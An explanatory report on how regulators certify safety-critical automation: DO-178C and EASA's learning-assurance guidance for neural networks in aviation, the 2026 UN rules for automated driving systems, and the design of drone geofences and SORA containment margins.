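Engineers can estimate failure rates too low to demonstrate by flying the aircraft if they test components separately and combine the results. Suppose a drone has two independent altitude sensors, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours, and it can fly safely on either. If both work at take-off, the chance that both fail during a one-hour flight is about one in 100 million. A laboratory could establish the rate for a single sensor by running dozens of them at once until they accumulate 30,000 hours without a failure. But the calculation assumes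 that the sensors fail independently. If ice could block both together, the risk would be much higher than calculated. A certifying authority therefore looks for common causes of failure as well as checking the numbers.

### Tracing software to its requirements

Software fails when an input triggers a mistake that was in the program from the start, not through wear as a sensor can. Two computers running the same program will therefore usually fail together. Because test hours and backup copies are weak evidence of software's safety, aviation authorities also examine how engineers wrote and checked it.

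The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) counts about 71 objectives in it, which apply fully or partly depending on how serious a failure would be. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to D, for software whose failure would have minor effects.

Much of the standard concerns traceability. If a drone must return to base when its battery falls below 25%, engineers break that requirement into detailed ones for reading the voltage, rejecting a faulty reading and sending the command to turn back. They link each detailed requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. Auditors can also trace the links from code back to requirements. Code that serves no requirement might make the drone do something nobody asked for, so the engineers must explain or remove it. At level A, the tests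 must also show that every condition in every decision in the code can change that decision's outcome on its own.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial aircraft crash on record resulted from a failure of software certified under DO-178 standards. This is strong evidence that the method produces code that meets its requirements, but weaker evidence that the requirements are right. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software acted as designed on false sensor data.

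### Why a trained network offers no trace

Suppose the drone uses a neural network to choose an emergency landing spot from camera images. The main requirement, that it never pick a spot with a person in it, is easy to write, but no engineer writes the rule for recognising a person. Training adjusts perhaps millions of numerical weights until the network gives good answers on example images. If it overlooks people under umbrellas, engineers can't fix the error by correcting a line of code.

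The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked on this problem for years. Their slides on a draft standard for machine learning, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrast source code, which engineers can trace to functional requirements, with a low-level design that a machine developed and people cannot directly understand. DO-178C's coverage tests also lose much of their value, because the code that runs a neural network is largely repeated multiplication and addition. A handful of images can exercise nearly every line without showing how the network will respond to the next image.

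A mathematical proof would be the best replacement. Levy and Perl describe earlier work in which researchers formally verified safety properties of a small network for avoiding aircraft collisions. But the computation grows so quickly with network size that Levy and Perl consider the approach unworkable beyond a few thousand neurons. Verification also requires full access to the network's internals, which a supplier may not want to give.

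One alternative is to test neural networks statistically. An authority would set the probability of failure it accepts and the range of inputs to which that limit applies. A tool called RoMA would then make many small random changes to an input and record the network's confidence in its strongest wrong answer after each change. RoMA fits a normal curve to those scores to estimate how often a wrong answer would cross a chosen threshold. On collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, its estimates came within 1% of the exact values in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

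RoMA estimates failures too rare to appear in the sample, apparently avoiding the 3/*n* bound, by assuming that the curve keeps its shape far out in the tail, where there are few data to check it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not follow a normal distribution for every kind of input. Small random changes to the input also leave out most of the new conditions a drone will meet. A network may correctly classify a speckled picture of an empty field and still fail to detect someone lying in tall grass. RoMA looks useful for comparing networks and rejecting fragile ones, but its accuracy on small networks does not establish that a drone will fail less than once in a million hours.

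### EASA's rules for machine learning

EASA's substitute for the missing trace is "learning assurance", which a 2024 concept paper from the agency defines as the planned actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The evidence comes from the data and training instead of the code. For the landing network, the designer would define the conditions in which the network must work, show that the images represent those conditions, and test the trained network on images it has not seen. The designer would also have to show that the network stays reliable under all foreseeable conditions, which is a demanding standard for a camera used outdoors.

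*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into evidence about the network. In the landing example, "daylight flights over suburbs" is clear enough for an operator, but a developer cannot tell from it how many images must contain long shadows, wet roads or children in costumes.

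EASA also sorts AI systems by how much authority they have.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1 | Supplies information (1A) or helps with a decision (1B) | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Cooperates (2A) or collaborates (2B), and can choose and carry out actions | Oversees everything and can override it at any time |
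| 3A | Decides and acts | Monitors from a distance and can step in |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Has no part in the operation |

These levels measure how much authority a system has, not how dangerous its failures are. An unsupervised system that adjusts the cabin lights has more authority than one that advises a pilot where to land, but its mistakes matter less. EASA therefore considers the severity of a failure separately, as it does for conventional software.

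The severity of a possible failure currently sets the tighter limit. In the 2024 paper, EASA said it would initially accept networks trained on labelled examples only at assurance level C or lower, which excludes aircraft functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. For networks trained on unlabelled data, it would accept only level D. The draft from SAE International and EUROCAE also sets level C as the highest level for aircraft, and it allows only networks that stop learning before they enter service. By August 2025, the draft had drawn about 1,800 comments in an SAE ballot, and the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026.

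The cap probably matters a lot for drones at SAIL V and VI, since EASA treats most failures that bring the drone down as potentially fatal. EASA's safety analysis for those levels does not give enough guidance to prove a learned function safe. France's civil aviation authority wanted to require applicants to consult EASA early if they planned to use machine learning, but EASA kept the wording that only advises it. EASA added that designers can use the analysis to show that a learned part has no effect on safety.

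A designer can do this by surrounding the network with conventional software. Aniculaesei cites a design by Guerin and colleagues for emergency landings in cities, in which a monitor runs alongside the module that selects the landing zone. If the monitor can reject every dangerous choice, the designer mainly has to prove that the monitor works. But a monitor for the landing network would also have to recognise people, so it may need a separate sensor or a network of its own. The approach works better when a simple measurement, such as altitude, is enough to detect a dangerous command.

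EASA began turning this guidance into rules in November 2025, when it published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, roughly levels 1 and 2. EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. Public comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to them. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general requirements to individual parts of aviation. EASA lists manufacturers of uncrewed aircraft among those affected. In the meantime, it applies its guidance to certification projects through special conditions, according to the EASA roadmap for AI.

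Drones that fly without a person overseeing them need rules for level 3. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that explores this level for the first time, including operations with no person present. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Consultation on the draft ended in August. Concept papers provide guidance and are not legally binding. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA does not expect to approve level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, or level 3B systems before 2050. Approval may come sooner given how quickly AI is improving, but those dates indicate how long after its invention a capable system could be approved.

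The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects that even the proposed rules may give AI too much authority. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that regulators should not grant AI even limited authority over safety-critical operations. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work and wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. EASA answered that its proposal limits how critical an AI system can be, forbids learning in service and requires continuous monitoring. Developers would train any new version offline and introduce it through a controlled change.

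EASA agrees with the pilots if by "the same standards" they mean the same failure rates. If they mean the same line-by-line trace, their demand would exclude almost every neural network, including one that demonstrably prevented accidents. The pilots have a stronger case about authority, because an override helps only if the person has time to notice a mistake and understands enough to correct it. EASA (2026) itself warned in a paper for an Asia-Pacific aviation conference that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and told authorities to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic when something goes wrong.

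## Approval of automated driving systems

Much of the software that driverless cars use to recognise pedestrians is trained on examples, so road authorities cannot approve it by tracing code to requirements, just as aviation authorities cannot for a drone's landing network. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted two sets of rules under which manufacturers argue that their systems are safe and support the argument with evidence. These are UN Regulation No. 185, which the UN circulated to governments as a draft in July, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (the GTR). Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US all supported the rules, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

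The rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task and exclude driver assistance, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles under Regulation 185. A motorway lorry and a city taxi with no driver's seat would go through the same procedure.

### What the manufacturer must show

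The manufacturer first describes the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system will drive. According to the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft GTR then sets general requirements. The system must drive without causing a collision, and must detect and respond to whatever is relevant to the driving task. If it cannot avoid a collision, it must aim to reduce the severity. The draft attaches no numbers to these requirements and does not mandate any particular technology.

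Requirements this general need interpretation, and even the definition of a road user is unsettled. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether a car would have to respond to insects if animals were included, and the group put off the decision.

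A **safety management system** is the company's standing process for finding, controlling and reviewing safety risks. It covers development, production and use on the road, and Sidley reports that it must include periodic independent internal and external audits. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority checks that the company's safety policy sets out who is responsible for safety and how staff are involved. The guidance also covers the qualifications of the people who make safety decisions. An auditor might ask, for example, who can stop a software release and whether that person has ever done so.

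The manufacturer combines simulation, track tests and driving on public roads, because each makes up for a weakness in the others. A simulator can run thousands of versions of a child stepping out between parked cars, which would be unsafe to stage on a road. A track test uses the real brakes and sensors. Road driving exposes the car to situations that the engineers did not think to simulate.

The manufacturer must show that its simulation tools are credible, for instance by running the same manoeuvre in the simulator and on the track and comparing the results. If simulated rain blurred the camera less than real rain does, tests would overstate how well the car can see. An amendment proposed in June (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026) would also require the manufacturer to document the scope and limits of each set of tools.

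Some systems can hand control back to a person in the car, so the manufacturer also has to run tests with volunteers. The European Commission proposed guidance that these volunteers should resemble the expected users and not just be engineers, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The manufacturer would also explain why it chose the number of volunteers it did.

The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), from the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, outlines the contents of a safety case for low-speed automated vehicles. The safety case describes the vehicle and its operation, and contains the safety analysis, the test results and evidence of the safety management system. It must also contain an argument that connects this evidence.

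Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car will not hit a pedestrian crossing a dark street. It argues that the car detects people in dark clothing at 60 metres and can stop from 50 km/h in about 23 metres, if it reacts within half a second and brakes firmly. Track tests could support both figures. But the argument holds only if nothing blocks the car's view, and someone who steps out from behind a van may be only 10 metres away. The manufacturer would need a further argument for that case, perhaps that the car slows down beside parked vans. The authority's reviewers should look for gaps of this kind.

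The authority then runs its own tests to confirm the claims. According to guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority can draw the scenarios from the system's description and the safety case, and set them inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. For example, if the manufacturer says the car works only in clear weather, the authority could test what happens when it drives into fog. The authority may run some of these tests in simulation, within the limits of the tools. If the car had a collision in earlier road testing, the manufacturer must explain the root cause. If the system contributed, the manufacturer must also, before receiving approval, show how it has dealt with the problem.

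After sale, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles' performance, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Each vehicle carries a data recorder for automated driving, and the manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret its output. The manufacturer uses what it learns to update the safety case. Serious findings can lead to suspensions or recalls.

Since serious crashes are rare, regulators would also like to learn from warning signs. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the European Commission presented research in October on two such signs, using a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored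 0.832. The distance measure is accurate enough to help investigators decide which recordings to examine, but it would produce many false alarms across a large fleet because normal driving is so much more common than crashes. The dataset also comes from human drivers, and driverless cars may get into dangerous situations in other ways.

### What "no unreasonable risk" requires

The rules require an automated driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The manufacturer has to show that the risk left after all its precautions is low enough to meet that standard.

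The careful driver used as a benchmark has no numerical definition. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the benchmark. One approach compares the system with a reference driver, perhaps using crash statistics. Another assesses behaviour, such as whether the car slows near a school as a careful driver would. The guidance presumes that no single approach is better, and a manufacturer may combine several.

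Whether a system counts as safer than human drivers can depend on which drivers it is compared with. The US average that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers. If those drivers caused a third of the deaths while driving 5% of the miles, the rate for everyone else would be about 0.76. A system that caused 0.9 deaths per 100 million miles would then be safer than the average driver but less safe than careful drivers. A taxi that drives only on slow city streets would need different figures. Under the draft guidance, manufacturers should therefore select and interpret driver data appropriately, but they have considerable freedom in how they do it.

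The question of whether a risk is unreasonable also applies after approval. SAE International proposed guidance under which a fault would count as an unreasonable risk only if it were frequent and severe enough within the declared operational design domain (ODD). A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag once a year would probably not meet that threshold, but one that does so every day on a motorway with lorries behind it probably would.

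### Why the drafters avoided fixed tests

A fixed test works well when one measurement captures most of the danger. An earlier UN rule on automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, used a model in which a careful motorway driver starts braking about 0.75 seconds after recognising that another car is cutting in. Nobody has a comparable number for a junction with cyclists, a broken traffic light and a police officer directing traffic.

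A list of tests for every such situation would be long and still incomplete. Manufacturers could also tune their systems to pass the listed tests without driving better elsewhere. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the drafts relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass or fail criteria. HORIBA MIRA had recommended safety cases because they let companies assure safety in different ways while giving the regulator a full record to scrutinise. The law firm Shoosmiths writes in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* that no single method of validation is enough.

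These are good reasons not to rely on fixed tests alone, but weaker reasons to abandon them, since a common test can expose a gross failure and let an authority compare two cars directly. China is adding standardised test scenarios to the GTR's approach in its national standard, according to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026). That combination seems sensible, provided that passing the common scenarios does not replace the rest of the safety case.

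### Why there are two instruments

Regulation 185 and the GTR contain similar requirements but belong to different treaties, because countries disagree about who should check a car before it is sold.

| | Regulation 185 | GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Who applies the requirements | A type-approval authority or its technical service | Whoever national law chooses, which may include a manufacturer that certifies its own vehicles |
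| Effect in other countries | Countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals | No recognition of approvals |
| How it becomes binding | It enters into force unless too many countries object | Each country writes it into its own law |

Mutual recognition matters to manufacturers because, as CTV News reports, they fear that a car developed for one market could be blocked from another. Under Regulation 185, a manufacturer could obtain one approval and use it in many countries. The United States does not issue type approvals, so it cannot join this arrangement without changing its system. The GTR gives the United States a version that fits self-certification, and its drafters proposed replacing a reference to the "approval authority" with "assessment".

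Recognition also means a country may have to rely on a safety case that another country's officials reviewed. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements for competent authorities would also apply to countries that receive approved vehicles. The British representative replied that the requirements would apply only to the authority that grants the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). If that authority missed a flaw, the cars could reach roads in several countries. The experts have since listed the mutual recognition provisions for review.

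Approving a vehicle does not settle where or how people may use it. The carmakers' association OICA welcomed the two drafts but told WP.29 that countries still needed to harmonise their rules on use.

### Which countries apply the rules

As of December 2026, no country can grant an approval under Regulation 185, because it is not yet in force. Countries can object until the end of January 2027, according to the formal notice from the United Nations, although UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month. If the regulation then enters into force, it will not bind countries that have objected or have said they do not intend to apply it from that date.

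The EU completes the adoption of a UN regulation by publishing it in its Official Journal, according to a European Commission (2025) proposal on UN vehicle rules. The regulation can then serve as a requirement for EU type approval or as an alternative to EU legislation.

The GTR is already a formal UN regulation, but it does not bind a country until that country writes it into national law. China appears to be among the closest to doing so. By June, its industry ministry had finished drafting a mandatory standard and was seeking final approval, according to Beijing Daily. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard sets more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which can operate without one inside their ODD. It also strengthens user training to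 prevent misuse.

Countries that support the GTR do not have to adopt all of it. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party to the 1998 Agreement should start a process to adopt some or all of the text. A party that concludes it cannot do so explains why to WP.29 in writing.

WP.29 also amended roughly 90 older vehicle regulations in June so that they can apply to cars without a steering wheel or other driver's controls. Otherwise, such a car could have an approved driving system but still be unable to comply with the rules for the rest of the vehicle.

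### The European Union

The EU has allowed type approval of fully automated vehicles since 2022, ahead of the UN, under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. The regulation's preamble lists elements that resemble the UN's, including a safety management system, checks on simulation tools and reports on vehicles in use. The regulation also sets parameters for traffic scenarios, so the authority has more definite material to start from than a safety case alone.

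The 2022 text gave an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, a tenth of the rate SORA allows for deaths on the ground caused by drones. Road testing before approval could not show that a system meets this target, for the same statistical reason that limits flight testing.

The original scheme relied on the EU's rules for small production runs, which capped passenger cars at 1,500 of each type a year. The cap limits the harm if an approval turns out to be wrong. Suppose 1,500 cars each drive ten hours a day, or about 5.5 million hours a year in total. At the target rate, they would cause about one death every two years. If the system were ten times as dangerous, they would cause five or six a year, and the authority could intervene before the fleet grew. But a small fleet takes longer to provide enough evidence of safety. Even with no deaths, these cars would need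 about five and a half years to show with 95% confidence that they met the target.

In its 2025 action plan for the car industry, the Commission set out to loosen the limit in stages, starting with automated parking. The current consolidated text of the regulation is dated 24 March 2026 and includes an amendment.

### Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates approval of the vehicle from the decision that it legally counts as self-driving. After the vehicle has type approval, the transport secretary can authorise it as self-driving if it can travel safely and lawfully without a person controlling it or watching the road in case they need to intervene. The government must publish safety principles, which should ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

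Authorisation also shifts legal responsibility. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding. A licensed operator must oversee any journey made without a person in that role.

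The separation lets Britain decide whether a car approved in another country drives safely and lawfully on British roads, a check that Regulation 185 would not provide by itself. However, the second process could delay a car whose safety case another authority has already examined. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, but allowed earlier pilots of passenger services.

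### The United States

The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for automated driving. A company can add a driving system to a car that meets the ordinary standards, self-certify the car and sell it without first showing NHTSA a safety case. States may set conditions for use on their roads, and NHTSA can act if it finds a defect.

A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals is harder to certify because some federal standards assume that a driver will use them. The manufacturer can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Because NHTSA must review each application, a company may face more federal scrutiny for removing the steering wheel than for automating the driving. In 2025 the agency announced it would speed up these reviews.

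Adopting the GTR would be awkward under US law. Sidley notes that federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, while a safety case depends on judgement. Sidley is almost certain that the United States will not write the GTR into its regulations, but expects it to influence what US regulators consider credible evidence.

Federal proposals have moved partly in that direction. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would submit independent assessments of their safety cases and safety management systems. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework. In July NHTSA also opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and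 monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The consultation runs until July 2027. Voluntary guidance may help careful companies, but no company would have to follow it.

### Who chooses the evidence

The main objection to this approach is that the manufacturer writes its own safety case. It decides which claims to make, how to argue for them and which evidence to include. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a system has a strong incentive to look for evidence that the system is safe, and even honest engineers may overlook a hazard.

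Safety cases have failed for other machines. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. They had treated the work as paperwork, and an independent adviser had not stopped them.

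The UN rules include several safeguards against this. Auditors examine the company as well as its documents, and the manufacturer must justify its simulation tools before relying on their results. The authority's own tests are probably the strongest safeguard before sale, because the authority can look for conditions that the manufacturer did not emphasise. After sale, crashes and other reportable events can contradict the safety case, however well it is written.

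Each safeguard still has weaknesses in its details. Under the draft guidance, test laboratories do not have to be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, the usual standard for laboratory competence. The manufacturer also gathers most of the data on its own vehicles, so the authority needs enough access and expertise to notice if something is missing. In September 2026 the UK identified assessments in Regulation 185 with no matching requirement, and requirements with no specific provision for assessing them, so an authority might accept a claim that those requirements are met without checking it.

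British officials have considered approving driving systems separately from vehicles, which would avoid repeated assessments when several carmakers install the same system. They also warned that if the system and the vehicle came from different companies, those companies might withhold information from each other and legal responsibility could become unclear.

Some of the newest driving systems use a single AI model for everything from interpreting camera images to choosing a manoeuvre. Japan told the UN's experts in October that such "end-to-end" systems can respond flexibly and need less detailed maps, but that investigators may struggle to reproduce their decisions or find the root cause of an accident. This weakens the rule on collisions during testing, because a manufacturer that hasn't found the cause of a collision cannot convincingly show that it has fixed it. Even if the manufacturer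 retrained the model and the car passed the same scenario, the car might fail a slightly different one.

The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system to cover training data, testing and changes to the model. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal would remove the need to reapprove each model update. Manufacturers could then correct faults quickly, but regulators would have to trust manufacturers' own processes even more. Regulators should at least require new tests when an update could change how the car drives.

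The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the rules a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's experts plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. If Regulation 185 enters into force on schedule, authorities could spend two years approving end-to-end systems without rules written specifically for those systems.

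## How a geofence works and how it fails

Regulators who approve drones and driverless vehicles usually assume the machine will stay within certain limits, and a geofence is one way to keep it there. NASA engineer Kelly Hayhurst, in slides for the International Civil Aviation Organization, calls the idea "conceptually simple". The system loads the limits, tracks the drone, detects an approaching violation and acts in time to prevent it. Hayhurst also lists difficulties, including poor data, inaccurate navigation, unreliable components and complicated areas.

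### Keep-in and keep-out fences

A keep-in fence surrounds the area where a drone may fly, and a keep-out fence surrounds a place it must avoid. A drone inspecting a factory might have a keep-in fence around the site and a keep-out fence around the staff car park. For years DJI, a leading drone maker, programmed its drones with keep-out fences around airports and prisons, but it has largely withdrawn them. Driverless taxis have a similar keep-in boundary around their service areas.

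Some fences are permanent, such as those around military bases. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd, 2021) contrasts these with dynamic fences, which software creates during a flight, for example around another drone. Authorities also need temporary zones that last for hours or days, such as around wildfires, because a permanent map can't show where fires will be. The US Forest Service reported 15 drone intrusions that complicated aerial firefighting in the 2014 and 2015 wildfire seasons, according to *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* (Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues).

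The simplest fence is a circle, defined by a point and a distance. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) also lists rectangles of latitude and longitude, and polygons defined by the coordinates of each corner. A polygon can follow the outline of a site more closely. Many fences also have a floor and a ceiling.

Under the EU drone regulation, member states publish "geographical zones". According to EASA, these zones normally protect the areas around airports and can also protect sensitive infrastructure or wildlife areas. Vagal and colleagues note that a zone database can include permitted hours, maximum heights and restrictions on noise or filming.

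An operator can load the data onto the drone before the flight, or the drone can fetch updates in the air. For Safeguard, a prototype geofence system that runs on its own hardware, NASA borrowed the standards that airlines use for navigation databases. These require the data to be accurate, complete and current, and to include a record of every change since the original survey.

### From position to response

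Most drones calculate their position from satellite signals, with help from motion sensors. The geofence software then checks whether that position is inside the zone, which is harder when the zone has an irregular shape.

To check whether a drone is inside a zone, software commonly draws a straight line from the drone to a point far outside the zone and counts how many times the line crosses the boundary. The drone is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. This works because each crossing switches between inside and outside, and the far end of the line is known to be outside. Suppose a zone is shaped like a U and the drone is in the gap between the arms. A line to the right crosses the boundary twice, once entering the right arm and once leaving it, so the drone is outside. For a circular zone, the software only compares the drone's distance from the centre with the radius.

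A line that passes exactly through a corner can cause a miscount. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes how NASA used mathematical proof tools to find such cases. Safeguard also runs a second method, which counts how many times the boundary winds around the drone. NASA tested the code on 500 polygons with 200 points each. Because computers round numbers, the code sometimes disagreed with the exact mathematics, and the engineers checked that this happened only very close to an edge.

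The software also has to predict when the drone will cross the fence. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes a monitor that measures the drone's distance to each side of the fence and estimates how soon it would cross.

The mildest response is to warn the pilot. The drone can also stop, turn back or land. Shankar and colleagues describe "rally points", preset places where a drone in trouble can circle or land if home is too far away. The most drastic response is to cut power to the motors.

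Software can also alter the pilot's commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of an F-16 in which the pilot deliberately turned toward restricted airspace and the software rolled the jet away. It returned control when the pilot flew away from the fence. On the next attempt, the jet reached its minimum altitude at the same time as the fence, and the software had to avoid both while limiting the force on the pilot to 4 g. A geofence that used only a map could have kept the jet out of the restricted airspace by flying it too low.

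### Why the fence must sit inside the true limit

A drone that starts to brake at the boundary will cross it. It may also be several metres from where its software places it. The warning line therefore has to sit inside the true limit by at least the following distance:

margin = position errors + (reaction time × speed) + stopping distance

EASA works through the sum for a multirotor flying at 10 m/s:

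| Part of the margin | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Position errors | 3 m satellite error + 3 m drift from the intended position + 1 m map error | 7 m |
| Reaction | 1 second × 10 m/s | 10 m |
| Stopping | 10² ÷ (2 × 9.81), with the drone tilted back at 45° | 5.1 m |
| Total | | 22.1 m |

At 20 m/s, the same drone would need 47.4 metres, because the stopping distance quadruples when the speed doubles.

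EASA's one second applies when a person has to start the manoeuvre. EASA accepts a shorter time for an automatic system, but automation is not always faster. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) measured a delay of about 1.03 seconds in an automatic system for a small drone. The system's satellite positioning was precise to within 2 metres.

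If the drone does not stop, the last resort may be to cut its power, and it then needs room to fall. *On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot* (2016) gives a simple design in which the drone cuts its own motors at an inner boundary, placed so that the fall ends inside the outer boundary.

In EASA's example, the drone flies at up to 100 metres, and errors and delays could take it to 113 metres. From there it would take about 4.8 seconds to fall and would travel 48 metres forward. Adding half the drone's width gives 48.8 metres. The edge of the planned flight area must therefore be about 71 metres from the nearest bystander, which allows 22.1 metres for stopping and 48.8 metres for falling.

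These margins use up a lot of land. If the operator controls a field 300 metres square, they can plan flights only within a central square 158 metres across, or 28% of the area. With the simpler buffer based on maximum height, the usable square shrinks to 28 metres across, less than 1% of the field. The operator therefore has a strong reason to calculate the fall properly.

The falling formula leaves out wind and air resistance. To measure their effects, Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020) cut the power to two multirotors in flight, as they report in *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*. They were preparing a competition in which drones would fly no faster than 5 m/s and no higher than 30 metres, in a 50-metre square about 27 metres inside the fence. By the falling formula, a drone would travel about 12 metres horizontally as it fell, which leaves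 about 15 metres for wind, position error and delay.

### SORA's layers

SORA arranges these margins in layers around the planned flight.

| Layer | What it is | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Flight geography | The space where the operator plans to fly | Normal procedures |
| Contingency volume | The margin around that space | The crew or the drone brings the flight back, or lands safely |
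| Ground risk buffer | The ground around the contingency volume | A drone that has left the contingency volume should come down here |
| Adjacent ground area | The surroundings that a runaway drone might reach | No planned flights |

In EASA's example, the contingency volume is 22.1 metres wide and the ground risk buffer 48.8 metres. The flight geography and contingency volume together form the "operational volume". If the drone leaves it, SORA counts this as a loss of control, and the crew should start emergency procedures immediately.

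In Step 8 of SORA, the operator assesses how much harm the drone could do if it escaped altogether. The adjacent area extends from the operational volume as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at its maximum speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. For a drone that flies at 30 m/s, that is 5.4 km. The operator calculates the average population density of this area, since a runaway drone could go in any direction, and checks for large outdoor crowds within 1 km.

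The three-minute figure is a convention, and a drone with 20 minutes of battery left could travel 36 km at the same speed. Dill and colleagues cite a 2010 case in which an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed US military helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington.

The containment requirement depends on the drone's size, its surroundings and its SAIL, the assurance level determined in SORA's earlier steps. The table below applies to a drone up to 3 metres across when buildings shelter most people in the adjacent area.

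| SAIL | Crowd of over 400,000 nearby | Crowd of 40,000 to 400,000 nearby | Smaller crowds, average under 50,000 people per square km | Smaller crowds, average under 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | Outside SORA | High | Medium | Low |
| III | Outside SORA | Medium | Low | Low |
| IV | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| V and VI | Low | Low | Low | Low |

A lower SAIL allows the drone to lose control more often, so it requires stronger containment.

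At low and medium containment, the drone should leave its operational volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours, or the designer can show that no single failure likely to occur in the drone's lifetime would make it leave. Medium containment also requires that no single failure can carry the drone beyond the ground risk buffer. A separate system that ends the flight can meet this requirement. High containment lowers the allowed rate of leaving the operational volume to once in 10,000 flight hours, and EASA must verify the design.

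These figures help explain why low containment is usually enough at SAIL IV and above. A drone that meets the SAIL IV limit of one loss of control in 10,000 hours also meets the limit of one escape in 1,000 hours.

The suburban delivery drone at SAIL III would normally need only low containment. If a stadium within 1 km of its route held an open-air match for 60,000 people, the drone would need medium containment or would have to avoid the area that day. Operators therefore need a procedure for finding out about scheduled events. At the medium and high levels, the buffer must also allow for wind, delays and likely failures. This may enlarge it enough to take in a more crowded neighbourhood, in which case the operator has to recalculate the ground risk.

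### Geo-awareness and mandatory containment

Geo-awareness is a weaker function than geofencing. Under EU law, it uses zone data from member states to detect a possible breach and alert the pilot, who is supposed to act. It doesn't have to stop the drone, so a pilot who ignores the alert can fly on into the zone. EASA uses "geo-fencing" only for an automatic function that prevents a drone from entering an area, and "geo-caging" for one that helps keep a drone inside an area.

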